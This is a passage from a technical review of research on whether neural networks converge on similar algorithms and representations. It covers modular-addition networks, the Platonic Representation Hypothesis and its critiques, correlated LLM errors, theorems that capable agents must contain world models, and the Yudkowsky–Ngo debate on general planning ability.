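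Stander and colleagues' explanation predicts that the networks would do better if they took the absolute value of each unit's input instead of replacing negative inputs with zero. Whether a unit's input is zero indicates whether a rearrangement belongs to a certain class. Replacing negative inputs with zero loses information because it makes them indistinguishable from inputs that were already zero. When Stander and colleagues switched the finished networks to absolute values, the error fell. The matrix explanation does not predict this improvement.

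Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each explanation had missed part of the structure. The matrices in the first explanation do matter, but they act by rearranging a small set of points the network has learned. For rearrangements of four cards, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

They tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on the five-card task, and less for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Researchers disagreed about which algorithm they had found even in networks this small.

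### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm if it is described more abstractly. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 66 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, it must be 3, 14, 25, 36, 47 or 58. If it also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6, it must be 47.

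With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, each step around the circle is 60°, so numbers that are 6 apart land on the same point, and that point shows their remainder on division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no frequency groups numbers this exactly, but at frequency 11 numbers that are 6 apart still land very close together. McCracken and colleagues call these looser groups approximate cosets. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of possible answers, and only the correct answer scores well at all of the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process as majority voting, in which units with different frequencies and positions on the circle cancel out each other's errors.

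The theory predicts that networks need few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved a formula for how many are enough. For a modulus of 59, five random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer's score leads every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

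McCracken and colleagues also tested whether the theory's assumptions about units hold in real networks. They fitted simple waves to the activity of units in Clock, Pizza and ordinary networks with one to four layers, then replaced that activity with the fitted waves. Accuracy usually stayed the same, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact classes, as the comparison with the remainder theorem suggests.

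The description is loose enough to cover quite different networks. Simple one-layer networks that receive the numbers without learned coordinates use every available frequency, 29 of them for a modulus of 59, while the others use a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. The claim is still more than a restatement of the task, because a network could in principle do modular addition without waves. The networks with non-circular coordinates are the obvious place to look for exceptions.

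### The same disc in Clock and Pizza networks

In December 2025, some of the same researchers made the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks are alike even in their internal representations (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

They start from the finding that a typical first-layer unit computes a sum of two waves, before the layer's simple rule applies:

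$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

The shifts $\phi$ and $\psi$ say where each wave peaks. If they are equal, trigonometry turns the sum into

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Together, all such units at one frequency encode only the midpoint, no matter how many there are, and the possible midpoints fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the units encode the two angles separately, and the possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the single circle of the Clock algorithm.

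Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, a disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the group of first-layer units they examined. They then trained hundreds of their own networks and found that the two shifts were usually close in both types. They counted the holes in the shapes, since a circle has a hole and a disc does not. Both types typically began with a disc and formed a circle in later layers. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead.

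So the disc is not unique to Pizza networks. The researchers' results undermine the original picture of two separate algorithms, but they do not show that the two types of network are identical. Some units in the Clock networks also respond directly to the sum of the inputs, which would not be expected in that layer if the networks used the Pizza algorithm. On the test of whether small changes to the two inputs have the same effect, the two types overlapped but differed clearly. By the researchers' measure, the gap between them was more than half as large as the gap between either type and the networks with a torus.

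Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include the torus networks in their claim by pointing out that a disc is a flattened torus. They argue that all the networks convert a torus into a circle, with different shapes in between. But the torus represents pairs of angles and the circle represents their sum, so this conversion is just modular addition described geometrically. At that level of description, the claim amounts to little more than that all the networks solve the problem with circles.

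### How the level of description changes the answer

Whether a Clock and a Pizza network are "the same" depends on what the comparison measures:

| What is compared | Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same for every sum |
| General method | The same: several frequencies together single out the answer |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same: mostly a disc |
| Effect of small changes to the two inputs | Different on average |
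| Frequencies | Can differ even between two runs of one design |

Zhong and colleagues emphasized the fourth row, while their critics emphasized the second and third. Both can be right about the same two networks, because whether the networks support universality depends on the level of comparison.

Differences at the lowest level can have practical effects. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks that used the same wave-based algorithm but spread it over different numbers of units. A standard training method concentrated the algorithm in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer units. This method steadily shrinks all weights, so units with a weak learning signal had faded. When Sager and colleagues made the signals equally strong, the number rose to about 254, and accuracy on unseen sums fell by two percentage points.

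The networks that spread the computation across more units were less impaired when the researchers deleted units. The concentrated networks learned subtraction more than twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle. Knowing the algorithm alone would not have been enough to predict either result.

The training process partly explains these similarities. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains mathematically why training tends to give each unit a single frequency. However, Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training a single unit does not always have this result.

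Modular addition doesn't require circles. An ordinary computer program can add one hour to another and subtract 12 if the total exceeds 12. A network with broader training also doesn't need a separate circle for every modulus. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

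## Large models: whether their representations converge

Researchers can work out the algorithm a small network uses to add hours on a clock, but they can't yet do this for a whole large language or vision model. They can still compare large models' representations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so networks trained only on photographs or only on text should come to represent it in similar ways.

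They suggest three reasons why this might happen:

- Each new task rules out some representations. Many are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer also work for judging distances and reading street signs.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks can get closer to it. Two small networks may each fall short in their own way.
- Training favors simple solutions, and there are fewer simple ways to fit the data than complicated ones.

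Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every kind of data records events completely. Some common training methods teach a network to make the similarity of two things $a$ and $b$ match

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

up to a constant. This compares how often the two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For example, if each appears in 10% of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 5%, the value is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. In the idealized world this number is the same for images and text, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities. Color gives some real evidence for this. When Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur together in photographs, the layout roughly matched both the one that language models learn from text and the one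 that people perceive.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and sentences do not contain the same information. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, because a single-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. The variety among chess and poker programs is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

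### Two measures of similarity

Suppose that a vision model receives photographs of five things and a language model receives their captions. Real models represent each item with hundreds or thousands of numbers, but here each model uses just one:

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Nearest in vision model | Nearest in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | Husky | Husky |
| Husky | 1 | 3 | Wolf | Poodle |
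| Poodle | 3 | 4 | Husky | Husky |
| Sofa | 7 | 9 | Poodle | Bus |
| Bus | 12 | 11 | Sofa | Sofa |

The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbors that the two models have in common:

$$\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{k\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $m_i$ is how many of the $k$ nearest neighbors of item $i$ are the same in both models. With $k=1$, the nearest neighbor is the same for three of the five items, so the score is 0.6. With $k=2$, both neighbors are the same for every item, so the score is 1. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing $n$ and $k$.

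Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes account of how far apart all the items are. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with a row for each item and a column for each unit of the network, after subtracting each column's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if rotating one arrangement and rescaling it evenly gives the other. With one number per item it is simply the squared correlation, which is 0.93 in the example.

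Huh and colleagues mainly used nearest neighbors, with $k=10$. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models.

The highest scores in this second test were about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 items, so the models clearly share some structure, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

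### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) identified two such reasons.

The first comes from width, the number of units in a layer. Even two tables of random numbers have a CKA above zero, because some of their columns match by coincidence. The more columns per item, the higher this false score. The widest models in the comparison had eight times as many columns as items.

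Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The calibrated score is

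$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. For example, a large pair of models with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 ends up with 0.17. A smaller pair with a score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1 ends up with 0.22, so the order reverses.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Calibration had little to remove from that score, because shuffled captions give a score of about $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the models' width.

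They also found that the models agreed on which items were neighbors but not on how far apart the neighbors were. They therefore proposed a weaker claim, that models converge on local neighborhoods, and named it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student. The new claim is compatible with the original hypothesis, since models that agreed on everything would also agree on neighborhoods, but the evidence for the original is now much weaker.

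### Agreement on relations, but not on distances

Unlike CKA, the nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why it survived the calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two with a measure that covers the whole set of items but ignores distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the five-item example, the two models' distances differ, but both trees run from wolf to husky to poodle to sofa to bus. Across the same 204 pairs of models, the trees always overlapped more than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

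You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighborhoods. However, the two measures overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor. This probably explains part of the 0.968 correlation between the tree scores and the nearest-neighbor scores.

They then required the models to agree on distances too. Each link that two models shared counted in proportion to the weight

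$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after putting both on a common scale. Here $\tau$ sets how strict the test is, with smaller values being stricter.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Nearest-neighbor score that remained | Tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
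| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, since a stricter test gives less weight to every imperfect match. The upward trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative. More capable models have more similar representations of which things are related, but there is much less sign of them converging on exactly how closely those things are related.

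### Larger collections of images and captions

The experiments of Huh, Gröger and You all used the same small collection of 1,024 captioned images. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbors of a photograph may not resemble it much, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the nearest-neighbor test with many more images for the models to choose from:

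| Images and captions to choose from | Score with 10 neighbors | Score with 1 neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more items to choose from, each model finds closer matches, but a vision model and a language model find different ones. Given a car, a vision model might pick photographs of cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions that mention the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared two vision models or two language models on the larger collections, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so using more items does not fully explain the fall in scores between vision and language models.

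The agreement between images and text remained stable as the collection grew when the test set the number of neighbors at 1% of the collection. So image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. In a collection of one million images, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also disappeared when the test used ten neighbors, but it returned when the test used 1% of the collection.

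Short captions leave out a lot, so Koepke and colleagues also tried detailed ones of up to 500 words. Agreement rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares all pairwise distances, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Missing information therefore explains only part of the gap.

They also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The vision models in this check all came from one family, so better vision models might still raise the limit.

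Agreement between two language models matters at least as much as agreement between language and vision models when judging whether separately built AI systems are alike. The agreement between language models is much stronger, but they usually also have similar training data and architectures.

### A possible explanation: shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why models might agree on neighbors and disagree on distances. They describe the representation of an item $X$ as

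$$f(X)=A\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M(X)\bigr)+\eta$$

- $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has. It is the same for every model.
- $M(X)$ records how much weight the model gives each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
- $A$ contains the direction in which the model represents each attribute.
- $\eta$ is error from limited training data.

A wolf and a husky are both canine, furry and four-legged, so any good model will put them fairly close together. But one model may give more weight to looks and another to whether the animal is tame, so the exact distance will differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if errors are small and attribute directions are nearly at right angles, the number of shared attributes almost determines which items are close. This could also explain the results of Koepke and colleagues, because in a very large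 collection many items share nearly all their attributes, so the weights determine which one is nearest.

Three experiments by Bangachev and colleagues support the theory. The first used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features often matched better between models than the original representations did. In the second, the match also improved when the researchers subtracted each model's average representation and rescaled the rest, which removes some of the differences between models. In the third, representations of common words matched better than those of rare words, as expected if part of the mismatch comes from a lack of data.

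### Similar processing of the question, different processing of the answer

Two models may represent a question in the same way but process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied this in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main analysis compared 14 of the models with one another.

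The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The nearest-neighbor score was also higher on the problems that few models solved, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems that most of them got right.

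The pattern varied by subject. It was clear in science and popular misconceptions, almost absent in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed have to use similar ones, while other subjects allow several. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs separate testing. They think the models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which leaves less room for differences between them.

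Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that models take in a question similarly but produce their answers differently. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so the size of the drop may depend heavily on how they grouped the layers.

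Their CKA scores are also uncalibrated. Each difficulty group had just over 200 problems, far fewer than the units in a layer, so the scores are probably too high. The nearest-neighbor results still suggest that the difference between hard and easy problems is real.

Even when models share information, it may have little effect on their answers. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed this information from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the test.

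A more direct test is to move activity from one model into another. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to translate one model's representations into another's. For three pairs of models that read text from left to right, the translated representation of a new question was closest to the correct match among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, in which the receiving model reads in both directions, accuracy was no better than chance.

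Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activity into the second model while it generated text. In one of the three left-to-right pairs, the resulting text was closest to the original question in 7 of 30 trials, and never when he inserted activity from an unrelated question. The other two pairs showed no effect. The sample is small and the insertion method may explain the weak results, but a successful translation does not guarantee that the second model can use the translated activity.

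### Language models that give the same wrong answers

Another way to compare models is to look at their mistakes. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they can still choose different wrong answers. If they usually choose the same one, this is better evidence of likeness than the fact that both failed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using results from two public leaderboards:

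| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often, with other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) separately found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The measure Goel and colleagues used adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to every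 answer.

Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, so two models that both answer correctly would be counted as making the same error. Both effects could be stronger for accurate models, because they get most straightforward questions right and a larger share of their errors is on misleading or faulty ones. The results show that capable models behave alike, but not that they have similar internal structure.

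Shared errors have practical consequences either way. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. In a hiring simulation, 20 employers each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently at random.

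### The world, the data or the architecture

Models could be alike because they represent the same world, learned from the same data, or have similar architectures. Only the first would give a strong reason to expect future systems with new designs and new sources of data to be alike too. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models toward the same design.

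Comparing networks before training shows how much of their similarity comes from architecture alone. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were more similar than trained ones, both in average CKA (0.864 compared with 0.612) and in nearest-neighbor score (0.592 compared with 0.435). They conclude that models start out similar and training drives them apart. For one pair of models with quite different architectures, Cárdenas Piepereit also found a much higher CKA before training, but the nearest-neighbor score rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. The two studies also used different methods to summarize a model's activity on each text, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting nearest-neighbor results. Neither study supports treating a high CKA between trained models as evidence of what they learned.

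The role of data is harder to isolate, because large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as showing that overlap in data and tasks causes similarity. Comparing vision models with language models reduces the overlap, and their representations still agree on broad categories. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so both kinds of data reflect a human point of view.

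Models can also be compared with human brains, which have a very different architecture. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies. Most fit a simple formula that predicts a person's brain activity from a model's activity on the same text, sound or images. Several found that larger models give better predictions, which López-Cardona and colleagues see as support for the Platonic hypothesis. However, when one study compared the models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Language models also learn from text that humans wrote, so they are not independent of human brains.

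Experiments that vary one factor at a time could separate the three causes:

| Experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Compare different architectures before training | How much similarity comes from architecture alone |
| Train one architecture on collections of data with more or less overlap | How much comes from shared data |
| Train different architectures on separate data from the same simulated world, then on data from different worlds | How much comes from the world itself |

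The third experiment is the most useful for predicting what future systems will have in common. If representations stay similar across architectures and separate datasets drawn from one world, but become less similar when the worlds differ, the similarity must come from the world. Chess comes close to the first half of this experiment. AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's handcrafted formula shared neither data nor architecture, yet both represented material and king safety. But chess is a far simpler world than the one language models learn about, and its rules reward only one goal.

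## What any highly capable system may be forced to contain

Measurements of existing models can show that they are alike, but not that future systems will have to be. A mathematical proof could show this for every system that meets its assumptions, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Since 2024, several researchers have proved such theorems about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. The theorems show that an agent that does well enough under many conditions, or at many goals, must contain information about how its environment works.

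### Coping with change requires causal knowledge

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that have to cope with changes in their environment. A causal model describes which things directly influence which others, and how strongly. A correlation is enough to predict a storm from a falling barometer, but only a causal model implies that pushing the needle down by hand won't bring one.

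The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a certain value, and the agent knows what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has effects that never alter the average score.

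The proof looks for points where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program has to say whether a patient is ill, and gets a point if it is right. It should answer "ill" whenever the probability of illness is above 50%. To find the normal probability $p$, researchers tell the program that somebody has infected a share $q$ of patients at random. The probability of illness is now

$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

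If the program switches from "healthy" to "ill" when $q$ reaches 37.5%, then $p$ must be 20%. The researchers repeat the exercise after telling the program that the town has cleaned its water supply. If the program now switches at about 44%, the risk with clean water is only 10%, so the water must affect the illness. An online post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains why the reconstruction can extend to indirect causes. To control an outcome despite any disturbance, an agent has to know its direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on.

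Real agents make mistakes. If the agent's average score is at most $\delta$ below the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, and for small $\delta$ the error grows in proportion to $\delta$. The reconstruction may also miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt proved the converse as well, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly the best decision after any of these changes, even if decisions are scored differently.

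The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a robot's movements or a move in chess. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

### Pursuing many goals requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their main theorem has four assumptions:

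- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- The agent accepts any goal that consists of up to $n$ steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It never chooses its actions at random.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

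The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture. It states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works 30% of the time, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

| Steps in the longest goals | Agent achieves 95% of the best chance | 50% | 5% |
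|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 29 | 92 |
| 101 | 7 | 9 | 29 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Even an agent with only a twentieth of the best possible chance of success must contain a fairly accurate model if it maintains that level over a thousand steps. The bound is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, an error of one percentage point is ten times the true risk, so an agent can satisfy the bound without knowing about the accident at all.

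The proof again relies on the agent changing its mind. Imagine a robot at a door that opens 30% of the time when it presses a button. It must press the button ten times, and it may choose between two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. Its first action commits it to one of them. The chances of success are:

| $r$ | Opens at most $r$ times | Opens more than $r$ times |
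|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches to the first goal when $r$ reaches 3 only if the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. More presses narrow this range. An agent that achieves half the best possible chance could choose wrongly when $r$ is 2 or 3, but not when it is 1 or 4, so we can still estimate roughly how often the door opens from its choices.

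Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that did not meet the assumptions. Their simulated environment had 20 states and five actions, and every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The models they extracted were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed. It makes the same choice whether the odds are 60 to 40 or 99 to 1, so nobody can work out the odds from its choices. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent need not contain any information about the probabilities.

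### Weaker assumptions and weaker guarantees

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed some of the assumptions. The result holds for agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between two goals by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that it is enough to offer the agent a choice between two fixed sequences, such as three openings in a row or eight failures in a row. These are simpler than the robot's goals above, which cover many possible sequences of openings.

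The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully see their surroundings, but this is less impressive than it sounds because an agent with unlimited time can achieve the goals in the proof by wandering at random until it reaches the right place. It needs to know how often the door opens, but not where the door is. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

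A more serious problem is that no realistic agent is equally reliable at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for imperfect agents whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal. Whatever failure rate $\delta$ below 100% we allow, such an agent exceeds it on some sufficiently long goal. Small errors can compound. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each step has 37% of that chance after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

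Lu and colleagues therefore prove a separate guarantee for each transition. If an agent is good at goals that depend on a particular transition, its estimate of that transition's probability must be accurate, however badly it does elsewhere. In the door example, for an agent that achieves 95% of the best possible chance of success on goals of 101 steps, the largest possible error falls from 7 percentage points to about 2. Their procedure compares the agent's answers with the true probability, so it can check what an agent knows about a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

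This version is more realistic, but it implies less similarity between systems. Two capable agents' models of the world must agree on the parts both have mastered, but can differ considerably on the rest.

### The format of the model

All these theorems are about information. Their proofs rely on what the agent does when given various goals, without examining its internals. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model, for example to plan.

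Even a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history would contain a world model by the theorem's definition, because someone could work out from its entries how often the door opens. The table would contain no simulation of the door and nothing that resembles planning.

In chess, a world model is just the rules. AlphaZero and Stockfish both have the rules because their programmers supplied them, but the two programs could still differ in how they search and evaluate positions. The theorems don't apply directly to chess programs, which have one goal rather than many.

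A second result by Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, concerns whether two world models that make similar predictions must have similar structures. A transducer is a simple machine with hidden states. At each step, it receives an action, produces an output and moves to its next state. For example, one machine outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as long as it receives the action "continue". If it receives "stay" instead, it outputs the next digit but does not advance, so the same digit is due again at the following step. This machine needs only two states, one for each digit that can be due. A machine with four states in a ring can do the same thing, and merging its opposite states turns it into the two-state machine.

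Sometimes there is no such common core. Cifuentes proved that some behaviors have implementations that differ greatly in structure, even if we allow approximate matches. The outcome is better for two special types:

- In predictive transducers, the hidden state contains nothing about the future that the past inputs and outputs don't already reveal. Each behavior has a single smallest version, and under some further conditions similar behaviors have similar smallest versions.
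- In linear transducers, each state is a list of numbers, and each step multiplies it by a matrix. For a large class of behaviors, the smallest versions of similar behaviors are nearly the same, apart from the choice of coordinates.

The theorems about agents show that a capable agent must contain the information, while the result on transducers shows that compact models in certain formats would be alike. Whether real networks use these formats is an empirical question. Cifuentes cites experiments that found the predictive kind of structure in language models but knows of none that looked for the linear kind. Large networks also have plenty of spare capacity, so their models may not be the smallest possible.

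### Yudkowsky and Ngo on deep patterns

Yudkowsky believes that powerful systems share more than information. He defended this view in 2021 in written debates with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky argued that solving a hard problem means finding actions whose results score highly by some measure, in a world too complicated for a manageable list of rules to cover. In his view, a system succeeds only to the extent that something inside it finds such actions, whatever the system is made of.

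He compared this to the laws that govern heat engines. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases it at temperature $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%, whether the engine uses steam, air or burning gas. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines respond to each refutation with a more complicated design, and Yudkowsky thought that people who propose powerful AI without dangerous planning abilities do the same.

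His main example was the human brain. It evolved among people who made stone tools and dealt with one another, yet it can design cars and prove theorems, and it has no special region for either. He also pointed out that a system trained to drive red cars would be very close to being able to drive blue ones. He argued that training AI on hard enough problems would similarly produce abilities that carry over to tasks its builders never intended.

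Some later evidence supports him. Richens and Everitt's converse result means that causal knowledge acquired for one purpose is also enough for other purposes in the same environment. Leela's policy network also seems to have learned to look ahead, although nobody programmed it to.

Ngo doubted that the abilities were so closely connected. Humans have all of them because evolution selected people for surviving and competing, and training on mathematics would not select for the same things. The language model GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while hardly pursuing goals. He thought an AI could learn to prove theorems far better than any human, perhaps by having one system set problems for another, without having goals about the outside world.

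Ngo also questioned whether Yudkowsky's idea was precise enough to test, and asked what it had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky replied that it was more like probability theory or calculus than a theory of gravity. People trust such tools because they understand why they work, and then only have to ask whether they fit the case. He admitted that he had not found a way to teach the idea. Ngo's objection remains largely unanswered, because the law for heat engines comes with a definition of an engine and a formula, and Yudkowsky offered neither for minds.

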